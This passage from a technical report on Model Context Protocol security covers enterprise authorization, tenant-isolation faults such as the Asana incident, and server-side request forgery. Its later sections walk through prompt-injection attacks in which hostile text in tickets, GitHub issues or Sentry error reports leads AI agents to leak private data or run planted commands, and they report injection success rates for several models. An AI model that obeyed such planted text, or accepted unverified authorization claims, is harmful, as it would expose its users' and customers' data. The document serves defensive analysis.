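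The best published sign of use at scale is a customer quote in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. An IT engineer at the finance software company Ramp reports 2,000 employees connected through Okta with "zero extra steps". The quote is decent evidence that the extension saves work, but it doesn't show whether the extension is secure.

### A gateway that makes the exchange

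An employer may also have clients that don't support the extension, such as agents its own developers built. *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* (Posta, Pathan and Kobler) describes how agentgateway, a project of the Agentic AI Foundation, handles these clients. The client signs the employee in as usual and sends its call to the gateway. The gateway exchanges the employee's identity token for an ID-JAG at the identity provider, then exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token at the provider's authorization server and uses that token for the call.

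In the sample configuration, an administrator sets the authorization server, the protected service and the scopes in advance, so a model behind the gateway can't widen its own access by requesting another scope. But the gateway holds client secrets for both exchanges and handles tokens for every employee who uses it, so an attacker gains more by taking over the gateway than by taking over a single assistant.

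### Doyensec's objections

The security company Doyensec reviewed a draft of the extension before it became stable. Its paper *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026), sponsored by the access-control company Teleport, raises four concerns, some of which now have at least a partial answer.

**Ending access.** When an employer revokes an employee's access, the identity provider can refuse to sign new assertions, but it can't recall an access token that another company issued. Anthropic warns tool providers that tokens they have already issued stay valid after a customer removes a user. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* therefore overstates the effect when it says that revoking access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. Doyensec also found no description of how to cancel access if an agent starts to misbehave.

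The delay depends on how long tokens last. In the examples in the draft by Parecki and colleagues, an ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. If the manufacturer removes an employee just after the identity provider signs an ID-JAG, the assistant could use it five minutes later and keep access for another 24 hours. With one-hour access tokens, the longest delay would be about 65 minutes.

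The provider's authorization server sets token lifetimes, so a customer has to ask what each provider allows, although Anthropic's launch post presents shorter lifetimes as something the customer's administrators can choose. A provider could also learn directly that a customer has removed someone from its staff directory. Exa requires customers to connect their directory and tells them that access stops when they remove someone in Okta.

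The extension does improve on the ordinary flow in one respect. The draft advises providers not to issue refresh tokens, so the assistant has to return to the identity provider for a new assertion, and the identity provider can apply the current policy each time.

**Scopes without consent.** A model can make the assistant request any scope that company policy permits, even one unrelated to the task, and no employee sees an approval page. Doyensec considers this acceptable for ordinary automation, where a person has chosen the steps, but not for a model that chooses its own steps.

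Approval pages are a weak safeguard. Tabata and Obuchi argue that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly. Losing these pages under central approval matters most when the assistant moves from reading data to changing it. Step-up authorization can normally ask the employee to approve the added access, but under central approval the assistant gets `tickets:write` without the employee being asked if the policy includes that scope. An administrator who wants a person involved has to leave the scope out of the policy or have the host ask for confirmation.

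Two servers can use the same scope name for different permissions. For example, the ticketing server and the e-mail server might both define a scope called `messages:read`. Both rely on the login company, so an ID-JAG for either one has the same `aud`, and only `resource` shows which server the manufacturer approved. If the login company ignores `resource`, an assistant with permission to read messages in tickets could get a token for the employee's mailbox.

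Version 04 of the draft, from May 2026, requires the authorization server to check `aud` and `client_id`. `resource` is optional, but the server must process it if it is present. Anthropic likewise tells providers to accept token requests that don't name a resource, because not every identity provider can pass the value on. A provider that runs several servers behind one authorization server can protect itself with distinct scope names.

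Doyensec also complained that the extension didn't explain how clients get their credentials. The draft still leaves this to the companies involved, although a client that uses a metadata document as its identifier doesn't need a separate identifier for each company.

If an ID-JAG works more than once, someone who copies it may be able to replay it to get several access tokens. Doyensec wants the specification to make each ID-JAG single-use, but the draft allows a client to submit the same one again when its access token expires.

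Anthropic's rules for tool providers are stricter than the draft and match Doyensec's advice. The provider must remember each assertion's `jti`, refuse it the second time, and reject the request if it can't check for reuse. The draft lets clients resubmit an assertion, but a client that does so will get an error from such a provider and must fetch a new one. Someone who steals an assertion would also have to authenticate as the client, which is difficult if the client holds a secret. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that only clients able to keep a secret use the flow.

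Doyensec would rather base enterprise access on certificates, with the client and server each proving that it holds a private key. This would make stolen credentials much less useful. Certificates would not help with the consent problem, so Doyensec also asks for separate protection of high-risk and irreversible actions.

### What the policy doesn't cover

Central approval determines whether an employee's client may connect to a server and with which scopes. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* notes that it doesn't inspect later traffic or evaluate individual actions. A policy that lets the assistant send e-mail therefore permits an e-mail that leaks ticket 48213 as well as a reply to the customer.

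The extension may even increase the number of connections that an attacker could misuse. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, individual approvals leave most of the available tools switched off. With central approval, an employee who would have connected three servers may have all 12 from the first day. For the manufacturer, that could mean close to 6,000 working connections, many of which nobody needs. Assigning servers by group reduces the number, but only if administrators don't enable every server for everyone out of convenience.

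A central policy also controls only the connections that go through it. An employee may be able to use another client and approve it under the ordinary flow. In Claude, administrators can require a connector to always use the identity provider. To prevent this in other clients, the tool provider has to require the managed flow for that employer.

### Agents without a user present

The ID-JAG flow begins with a person signing in, but the person doesn't have to be present afterward. An identity provider may accept a refresh token from an earlier sign-in in place of a current ID token. Auth0 offers a service that stores this refresh token and obtains new assertions whenever an application needs them, without prompting the person. The agent can then keep working overnight in the employee's name, as long as the identity provider keeps approving its requests.

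Some agents, such as a scheduled job that closes old tickets, don't act on behalf of an employee. For these, Model Context Protocol has a separate extension called OAuth Client Credentials, in which the program authenticates as itself. The ticketing company can't rely on an employee's permissions, so it has to decide what the program itself may do.

The program still has to prove its identity, often with a secret that somebody has copied into its settings. *Workload Identity Federation* removes the need for a stored secret. The cloud platform that runs the program issues it a short-lived signed credential, and an authorization server that trusts the platform exchanges the credential for an access token. The latest Model Context Protocol roadmap lists this among the work still to do. The maintainers want to combine it with ID-JAG and standard token exchange in one recommended path for agent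 identity, but they haven't finished defining that path.

The roadmap also includes finishing support for *DPoP* (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which protects against the use of stolen tokens. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the public key, and the client signs a proof for each request with the private key. Someone who steals only the token can't produce the proof.

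DPoP is optional in the ID-JAG draft. An identity provider that doesn't support it may ignore the client's proof and return an ordinary assertion without warning. The draft therefore advises the client to check the assertion for the `cnf` field, which identifies the key. Even when DPoP works, it only shows that the right program made the call, and an assistant that has followed a hidden instruction would still sign its requests correctly.

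Delegation to sub-agents is the least settled part. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant has one sub-agent read tickets and another write replies. Ideally, the first would get a token that can only read tickets, and the ticketing company could see which agent was using it. The draft reserves an optional field, `act`, for the agent acting on the employee's behalf, but doesn't define how an identity provider should verify that agent or when to fill in the field. Parecki and colleagues warn that, without careful checks, a client could combine an employee's valid token with an unrelated agent's token and overstate what that agent may do.

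The maintainers' roadmap also includes narrower authority for sub-agents. For now, an ID-JAG without `act` identifies the employee and the client, so the ticketing company can't tell from it which of the assistant's sub-agents will use the access.

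## Faults inside the tool provider's service

A call can pass all of the calling company's checks and still go wrong at the provider. If the ticketing company's program returns another customer's ticket, no setting available to the pump manufacturer could have prevented it.

### The Asana incident

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 for customers who opted in. A fault in the server could let users at one company see another company's data. According to UpGuard (2025), the fault appears to have been there from the first release. Asana discovered it on 4 June and took the server offline.

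A provider with many customers has to keep its tenants apart each time its program looks something up. Here are two ways the ticketing server might search for a ticket:

```text
Without tenant isolation:   id = 48213
With tenant isolation:      id = 48213 AND tenant = TENANT-FROM-VERIFIED-TOKEN
```

Both searches work when an employee asks for one of the manufacturer's own tickets, so ordinary use may never reveal the problem. If the ticket number belongs to another customer, the first search still returns the ticket, while the second returns nothing. A broader search, such as one for all open tickets about leaking seals, could return other companies' tickets by accident.

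Asana's fault may have taken a different form. The security training organisation SANS described the cause only as incomplete enforcement of access controls. Users could read only the types of data that their own permissions allowed, but they could read other customers' data as well as their own.

The first public sign of the fault was a status notice from Asana, which IsDown copied in *Outage in Asana* (2025). It listed the shutdown as "MCP Maintenance", a minor event that began on 5 June. Asana wrote to the affected customers on 16 June, 12 days after it found the fault, and the server was running again on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand and could decide not to.

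The notice went to every customer with at least one user of the MCP server. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the number affected at roughly 1,000, out of more than 130,000 paying customers. A customer had to fill in a form to get a list from Asana of its users whose data others might have read. Customers could also request logs and metadata for those users.

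Asana asked customers to review what they had received through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. This is hard when a model has processed the data, because another company's information may remain only as a sentence in a summary. SANS advised administrators to check AI-generated summaries and answers too.

It is still not known whether anyone read another company's data, or how many records, if any, crossed between companies. UpGuard reported no indication that other users had viewed such data or that attackers had exploited the fault. The evidence shows only that data could have leaked for a month, so TechRadar's description of a platform "leaking data for a month" overstates it. The figure of 1,000 probably counts customers who used the server, since those are the ones Asana notified.

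Asana said it would provide its post-mortem on request. It did publish one on its status page for a three-hour outage in November 2025, which affected about 100 users of the same server. A failure at Cloudflare, whose storage service the server relies on, caused the outage. A customer's call to Asana can therefore also depend on a supplier the customer did not choose.

### Servers that fetch addresses for their callers

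Server-side request forgery threatens tool providers as well as clients. A provider's server is vulnerable if a tool takes a web address, or part of one, from the caller and fetches it without checking where it leads. The request comes from inside the provider's network, so it can reach systems that outsiders can't. An attacker may be able to read internal data or steal credentials that the provider uses for all its customers.

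The attacker can be someone other than the caller. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a malicious prompt in data as another possible source. The manufacturer's assistant could therefore pass an attacker's address to a provider without anyone at the manufacturer knowing.

On 6 October 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that five organisations had fixed this type of flaw after reports from an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin:

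| Organisation | Where the flaw was | What is known about the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google | MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | Blocks forbidden address ranges and guards against names that change their destination after a check |
| JPMorgan Chase | A documentation-search server in its open-source repository | Deployed, according to Mohiuddin |
| Weaviate, a database company | Address settings in its Google module | Allows only Google's own service addresses |
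| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | The official server for France's open-data platform | Fixed, according to Mohiuddin |
| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | Its MCP server | Fixed, according to Mohiuddin |

The Google case has the strongest evidence because Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credited Mohiuddin in its advisory. For the other four, Stanciuc relies largely on Mohiuddin's own account. Mohiuddin also reported findings still open at five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims.

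In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, because its cause was structural. The five cases fit that prediction. JPMorgan's is the strongest evidence, because its developers introduced the flaw while adapting an Amazon project that never fetched caller-supplied addresses. One of the two fetching tools in their version checked addresses against an approved list, but the other accepted any address. Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, so the cases can't show what share of servers have it.

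Google's project had a second flaw of the same type. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a tool for fetching healthcare records that accepted an address without checking it and could expose credentials. Fixing one tool would not necessarily have fixed the other, which is a reason to put the protection in one place that all outgoing requests pass through.

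The safest remedy is to build the address from fixed parts, so that the caller never chooses the destination. A tool that must accept addresses should allow only approved destinations. The protections recommended for clients, such as refusing private network addresses and using a filtering proxy, also work here. The proxy helps even when a developer forgets a check.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance discusses request forgery only for clients and authorization servers. It doesn't discuss addresses in tool arguments, so a tool developer could easily conclude that the guidance applies to somebody else. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, makes the broader complaint that the specification defines no normative security requirements. That was wrong even in June,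 when the version in force already had binding rules on tokens.

### State that the client carries

Server developers have some new duties in version 2026-07-28. Without protocol sessions, a server that stops partway through a task to request input needs another way to keep track of its progress. It can put this state in a field called `requestState` and send it to the client, which returns it with the requested input.

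When the e-mail server asks the employee to confirm a recipient, its result might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_recipient": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Send this message to CUSTOMER-ADDRESS?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
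          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "SERVER-STATE"
}
```

`SERVER-STATE` might record the tenant, the draft and the step the server had reached. The client must return it unchanged and must not read it, but an attacker's client can ignore these rules. If the e-mail server trusts the returned value, another customer could change the tenant and the draft and make the server act on the manufacturer's mail.

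Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore tells servers to treat returned state as input from an attacker. If the state influences access or the server's decisions, the server must protect it against changes and reject any state that fails the check. A common method is to attach a tag:

tag = HMAC-SHA256(key, state)

HMAC computes a tag from the state and a secret key that only the provider has. When the state returns, the server recomputes the tag and compares the two. Anyone who changed the state would need the key to produce a matching tag.

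The tag doesn't stop somebody from copying valid state and sending it unchanged. To prevent this, servers should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call, and check them all when the state is returned. The server will then reject state issued to one employee if another presents it, or if someone attaches it to a different call.

Even with these checks, the same employee's client could return the same state twice before it expires, and the server might send the e-mail twice. To prevent this, the server must keep a record of used state. If the provider runs many copies of the server, they all need access to that record, so one-time actions still need some of the shared storage that the new design was meant to avoid.

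Development kits differ in how much they help developers protect state. The official Python kit has a layer that seals all outgoing state and verifies it on return, as described in Model Context Protocol's *request_state*. The beta of Model Context Protocol's second TypeScript kit applies no protection unless the developer turns it on. The supplied TypeScript helper signs the state but doesn't encrypt it, so anyone who holds the state can read it. Two providers could both advertise support for version 2026-07-28 but protect state differently, and their customers wouldn't see the difference.

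### Akamai's warning

Before the new version was final, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, which sells protection for websites and APIs, warned in *The New MCP Specification* that guessable identifiers or unchecked state could let an attacker take over another user's workflow or act across tenants. They welcomed the end of session hijacking, but concluded that server developers alone must now build the protection.

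On 25 June, a month before the final version, SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) covered this analysis, which was based on the release candidate. The risk it describes is real, and the final text addresses it directly. The analysis is right that developers still have to build the protection, but "entirely" is too strong because the specification now states when protection is mandatory and what the protected state should contain. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the specification leaves open the encoding, key handling, the policy on repeated use, the size limit and the layout.

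Zavodchik and colleagues also overstate the change to authorization. They describe a forced move to strict OAuth 2.1, but authorization remains optional in MCP. Their warning about the `_meta` field is sounder. A client can put any tenant name there, and nothing in the field proves that the name is correct, so a server has to take the tenant from the verified token.

MCP's extension for long-running tasks adds a risk to the service's availability, because these tasks take few computing resources to request but can take many to carry out. One customer could start many of them and disconnect, leaving the service slow or unavailable for other customers. The provider can address this by limiting how much each customer can run.

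### Results that may be shared between users

The other new duty is to set the `cacheScope` label correctly. A reply marked "private" may be reused only under the same authorization, so each access token needs its own cache. A reply marked "public" may go to any user, even if the server required a token to produce it.

Suppose an administrator at the manufacturer asks the ticketing server for its tools, and the list includes one for deleting tickets. If the ticketing company marks the list "public", the manufacturer's gateway may give the same list to everyone. The damage is small if the server checks permissions on each call and refuses an ordinary employee's attempt to delete a ticket. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* requires that check and forbids servers from relying on the label alone for access control.

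The server can't make that check when the stored reply itself contains the private data. The labels apply to *resources* as well as tool lists. Resources are documents and other data that a server offers for reading. If the ticketing company marks a customer's service contract "public", a shared gateway can give its stored copy to another user without contacting the server. That user could even work for another company, if an outside firm runs the gateway for several customers. The contract's privacy then depends entirely on the label being right, yet the specification says only that implementers "should" ensure that it is.

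The cache labels don't apply to the results of tool calls, so ticket 48213 can't leak through a shared cache when the assistant fetches it with `get_ticket`. Clients also must not cache a reply to a request that carried `requestState`. The official Python kit for Model Context Protocol marks every reply "private" with a lifetime of zero by default, so a leak there requires a developer to mark a reply "public" when it should be private. Zavodchik and colleagues don't include cache sharing among the new risks, although a wrong label could expose data to another user without any attacker.

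### What providers leave to customers

Providers present connecting as the customer's decision. Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action". It suggests that customers grant minimal access, have a person review changes, vet and pin their tool sources, and log what their agents do. The risks it lists are hidden instructions, malicious or altered servers, and misleading names. It doesn't list tenant-isolation faults in a provider's own server, and the measures it suggests would do little to prevent them.

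The Asana incident partly supports Atlassian's view. Asana notified only customers whose staff had used the MCP server, so companies that stayed disconnected appear to have been unaffected. Narrow permissions would probably have helped less, because the types of data a user could see depended on that user's own permissions. A company that restricted its own assistant would have limited its staff's view of other companies' data, but might not have protected its own.

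The people responsible for this choice also need a way to make it. Asana lets administrators on its Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans allow or block MCP clients. On other plans, a senior administrator can ask Asana's support staff to block the older beta connection.

After connecting, a customer can check some of the provider's duties and has to take others on trust:

| Provider's duty | What a customer can check from outside |
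|---|---|
| Keep tenants apart | Very little, unless the provider agrees to a test with two separate tenants |
| Control where its server sends requests | The version number, if the customer runs the software itself; otherwise only what the provider discloses |
| Protect state that clients carry | Very little, because a compliant client must not read or change it |
| Label cached replies correctly | The label on each reply, which the customer can compare with the content |
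| Refuse calls to tools that a user may not use | Whether the server refuses such a call from a test account, if the provider permits the test |

The last check matters because a server may hide a tool from a user but still run it when that user calls it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* treats an MCP server as an ordinary web API that accepts requests from any program, so leaving a tool off the list doesn't protect it.

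A marketplace listing is weak evidence that anyone has made these checks. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX, a security company, found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed servers. Some had expired domains, and others ran through tunnelling services meant for consumers. A customer can spot both problems before connecting, but a server with neither can still confuse one tenant with another.

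A wrong cache label is the easiest fault in the table for a customer to guard against. Clients and gateways may reuse "public" replies but don't have to, so the manufacturer can set its own gateway to treat every reply as private. This setting causes some extra requests and has no effect on caches that other companies run.

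## Instructions hidden in tool results

A ticketing server can work as designed and still return text that misdirects the manufacturer's assistant. It passes on what customers wrote, and anyone can submit a ticket by claiming to have a broken pump. Public issue trackers, mailboxes and error logs also take in text from strangers.

An employee who opens the ticket knows that a customer wrote it and customers don't give orders to the service department. The model has to work this out from the text itself. According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions.

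### From ticket 48213 to an unwanted e-mail

Suppose an outsider writes ticket 48213 and includes instructions for the assistant to look up other customers' tickets and put what it finds in the reply. The employee hasn't read the ticket and, as usual, asks the assistant to read it and e-mail the customer an answer.

1. The client calls `get_ticket`, and the ticketing server returns the ticket's text with the passage in it.
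2. The model treats the passage as part of the job and calls the ticketing server again for other customers' tickets. The employee has access to them, so the server returns them.
3. The model writes a reply that contains the other customers' details, and the client passes it to the e-mail server.

The e-mail company receives arguments like these:

```json
{
  "to": "CUSTOMER-ADDRESS",
  "subject": "Your ticket 48213",
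  "body": "REPLY-WITH-OTHER-CUSTOMERS-DETAILS"
}
```

The message goes to the right address, because the employee wanted to answer the person who wrote the ticket, and that person is the attacker. A rule that lets the assistant write only to customers with an open ticket would not block it.

The access checks also pass:

| Check | Why the calls pass |
|---|---|
| Token is authentic and unexpired | The login company issued it to the employee's assistant |
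| Audience | Each call carries the token for the server that receives it |
| Scope | `tickets:read` covers all the tickets, and the e-mail token covers sending |
| Tenant | Every ticket belongs to the manufacturer |
| Employer's policy | An administrator approved both servers |

These checks establish that the assistant is authorized to make each call on the employee's behalf. It is authorized here, so making the checks stricter wouldn't help.

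### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data this way when an assistant has:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an outsider can write
- a way to send data out

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and the ability to send data out. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. For example, an assistant that can't send anything can't deliver the private data it found, and an attacker can't plant instructions for an assistant that never reads outsiders' text.

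In the example, the ticketing server supplies both the private data and the outsider's text. If the manufacturer grants it only `tickets:read`, it offers no obvious way to send data out. The e-mail server only sends messages, so it provides a way out but no private data or outsider's text. Each company could review its own server thoroughly and find it safe, because the danger arises when the manufacturer connects both to one assistant. An employer that switches on 12 servers for everybody has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs to consider, and no provider knows which other servers a customer has connected.

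The combination can also involve the agent's own abilities. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity Labs published findings about Cursor, a coding agent, connected to a server for Jira, Atlassian's ticket-tracking system. Snyk Labs (2025) explained that hidden text arriving through the Jira server could compromise Cursor. Atlassian doesn't make Cursor and can't decide what the agent may do with a ticket.

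Data can leak through tools in ways that are easy to overlook. A comment on a ticket can leak data if an outsider can read the ticket. A tool that only fetches web pages can also leak data, because the address it requests can contain data, which then reaches whoever runs the website.

The three conditions apply to data theft, but hidden instructions can cause other damage even when not all three are met. For example, an assistant that is allowed to close tickets could close the wrong ones without any data leaving the company.

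### What researchers have demonstrated

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes an attack that needed only one MCP server, GitHub's official one. The researchers tested it with the Claude Desktop application and the model Claude 4 Opus. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, and outsiders can file issues, such as bug reports, on public ones. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then planted an issue in the public one. The attack could work only if the assistant had access to the private repositories and the owner asked it to look through the open issues.

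The assistant read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to the project that anyone could view. The leaked details included names of private projects, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Invariant said that GitHub's server code had no flaw to patch and that the problem affects any agent that uses the server. It proposed a rule, enforced by its own product, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories. It would protect the pump manufacturer less, because the hostile ticket and the private tickets are in the same system.

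GitHub (2025) added a narrower safeguard that August. Its remote server now scans the inputs of tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets, such as keys, and by default blocks calls that contain them. GitHub presented this partly as help against injected text that tricks agents into pasting credentials. The scan would probably have missed everything in Invariant's demonstration, because salaries and project names aren't credentials.

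A demonstration from June 2025 comes closer to ticket 48213. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the network security company Cato Networks tested Atlassian's MCP server with Jira Service Management, a product for support desks. Outsiders submit tickets in this product, and support engineers with much wider access handle them. The attack needed an engineer to process the outsider's ticket with an AI tool connected to the server. The tool then fetched internal data with the engineer's permissions and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider, who had never signed in to the MCP server, could read it.

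If the manufacturer's assistant had both `tickets:read` and `tickets:write`, the ticketing server alone would meet all three conditions, so removing the e-mail server would not make the assistant safe.

On the day Cato published, Willison (2025) wrote that he didn't know whether Atlassian had responded with a fix, and that it was hard to see what Atlassian could fix.

 

Cato advises its customers to use a rule in its own product to block or flag every remote tool call that creates, adds or edits something. Blocking all of them would also stop the assistant from doing much useful work. Willison's narrower and probably more practical advice is to require a person's confirmation before the assistant posts any reply that an attacker might see.

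Waizel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack in which an intruder takes over a business partner's e-mail account and submits a request with hidden instructions. When a product manager later answers it with an AI tool, the tool adds a malicious link to every open issue. The employee who clicks the link the next day has never seen the original request. No data leaves the company until after that click, so confirming outgoing replies wouldn't prevent the attack.

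The newest of these cases, from June 2026, ends with code running on a developer's computer. Sentry records errors in running software. Websites that use it contain a key that Sentry designed to be public and that anyone can use to submit an error report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that Tenet submitted false errors containing what looked like repair advice. The planted text looked identical to Sentry's own template when Sentry's MCP server returned it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

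The attack worked only if a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors and the agent had permission to run commands. The agent then ran the planted command with the developer's privileges, so the attacker could get passwords, cloud keys and the addresses of private repositories. The attacker needed no separate tool to send the data out, because code running on a connected computer can usually send data itself.

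Tenet's attack succeeded in 85% of controlled tests with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes them as organisations with exposed keys, which means an outsider could submit a false error to them. Some of these organisations may have no agent that reads the errors.

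Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. An attacker who words the text differently would get past such a filter. Sentry has a point, though, because an error report must contain whatever the failing program produced, and Sentry can't know which agents will read it or what they may do. Tenet released a tool, Agent-JackStop, to reduce the risk on the agent's side.

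### Demonstrations and known harm

All of these cases come from security researchers. Invariant attacked its own demonstration account, and Cato published a proof of concept. Neither is evidence that a criminal has stolen a company's data through these servers.

Tenet also got coding assistants inside over 100 businesses to run its harmless test code, and one of those businesses was a technology company in the Fortune 100. This shows that planted instructions work on agents in real workplaces, not only on agents that researchers configured themselves. Because the code was only a test, the result doesn't establish that anything was stolen.

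The lack of a known theft is only weak reassurance, because a company could lose data this way and have nothing in its logs that looks like a break-in. Every call in such an attack comes from an approved program with a valid token, and Tenet found that ordinary security products didn't flag the activity. Most of the companies behind these demonstrations also sell protection against the attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger but doesn't invalidate the demonstrations.

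### How often models follow hidden instructions

AI developers now measure how well a model resists such instructions before they release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for *indirect prompt injection*, in which the hostile text arrives through material such as a tool result. In June, Anthropic reported that the previous model, Mythos 5, had achieved the best result then known on an injection benchmark by the company Gray Swan.

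OpenAI's results for the three GPT-5.6 models, updated on 3 August, show how often attacks succeed, which a ranking doesn't. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of about 3% to 4% for indirect attacks. Digital Applied (2026) extracted coding results from Anthropic's June system card, and hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April.

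| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, average across OpenAI's tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same | 3.32% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with an attacker that adapts and 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
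| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer, one attempt, extended thinking | 0.43% | hugobowne |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browsing, no added safeguards | 0.68% | hugobowne |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt, extended thinking | 17.8% | hugobowne |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browsing, no added safeguards | 80.41% | hugobowne |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are safer. Comparisons within one test are sounder. In browsing, the rate fell from 80.41% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, to 0.68% for Mythos Preview two months later.

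Progress has been uneven across tasks. Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, resisted injection in coding better than Opus 4.8, so the older Mythos Preview probably did better still. A company that upgrades its assistant's model can't assume the new one resists hidden instructions better on the company's own tasks.

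GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, against 3.77% of indirect ones. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap matters for MCP because tool results carry indirect attacks. OpenAI's percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in its test environments, not the probability that a company will suffer a breach, which also depends on how many hostile tickets arrive and what the assistant can do.

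### Why one attempt is the wrong measure

An outsider can submit more than one ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate of 3.77%, 20 attempts would give 1 − 0.9623^20, or about 54%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate the risk. For Opus 4.6, at 17.8% per attempt, it gives about 86% after ten attempts, but VentureBeat reports a measured rate of 78.6% after 200. This is probably because attacks succeed almost at once in some test scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. The 54% is therefore probably too high for Sol, but an attacker with many attempts still does much better than the single-attempt rate suggests.

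The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without added safeguards. The newer Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 2.09% on the coding test in June, probably because that test was harder, not because the model was worse.

Tenet's 85% does not contradict the rates below 4%, because the tests measured different things. OpenAI averaged over many attacks and environments, whereas Tenet reported how well one prepared attack worked in a setting it had chosen. Tenet's planted text also fitted the task. The developer had asked for errors to be fixed, and the error report seemed to explain how to fix them. A model can more easily learn to ignore a strange request in a recipe or a news article than plausible repair advice in a repair task.

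Very low figures need similar care. With Anthropic's added safeguards, the browsing rate for Mythos Preview fell from 1 success in 148 cases to none. If those cases were a random sample, no successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. But attackers don't choose their methods at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, and the same applies here.

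### Training and added safeguards

Developers train models on attacks to teach them to resist them. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which produced the direct attacks in the August tests. In December 2025, OpenAI had also released a newly trained model for its browser agent after its own testing found a new class of injection. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company still considered the threat unlikely to disappear soon.

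The drop from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is the largest measured improvement here, but it can't be attributed to injection training alone because the two models differ in many other ways. The cause may not matter to a calling company, since it benefits by choosing a robust model and neither tool provider has to change anything.

Safeguards around the model add protection, but the amount varies widely. In browsing, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from 80.41% to 7.43%, or by about nine-tenths. In computer use, they cut the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, or by about a quarter. A developer that published only the browsing figures would give a much better impression than one that published only the computer use figures.

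Mythos 5.1 also accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's general audit of its behaviour. An injection benchmark may not capture this weakness. Hidden text in a tool result could contain such a claim, for example that a manager has already approved a refund. The audit didn't test injection, so it's unclear how large any effect would be.

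### Keeping data apart from instructions

The protocol delivers tool results separately from the employee's text, so the host can label each by its source and tell the model never to follow instructions in a result. Tenet's tests suggest that these measures are unreliable, because the agents ran the planted code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

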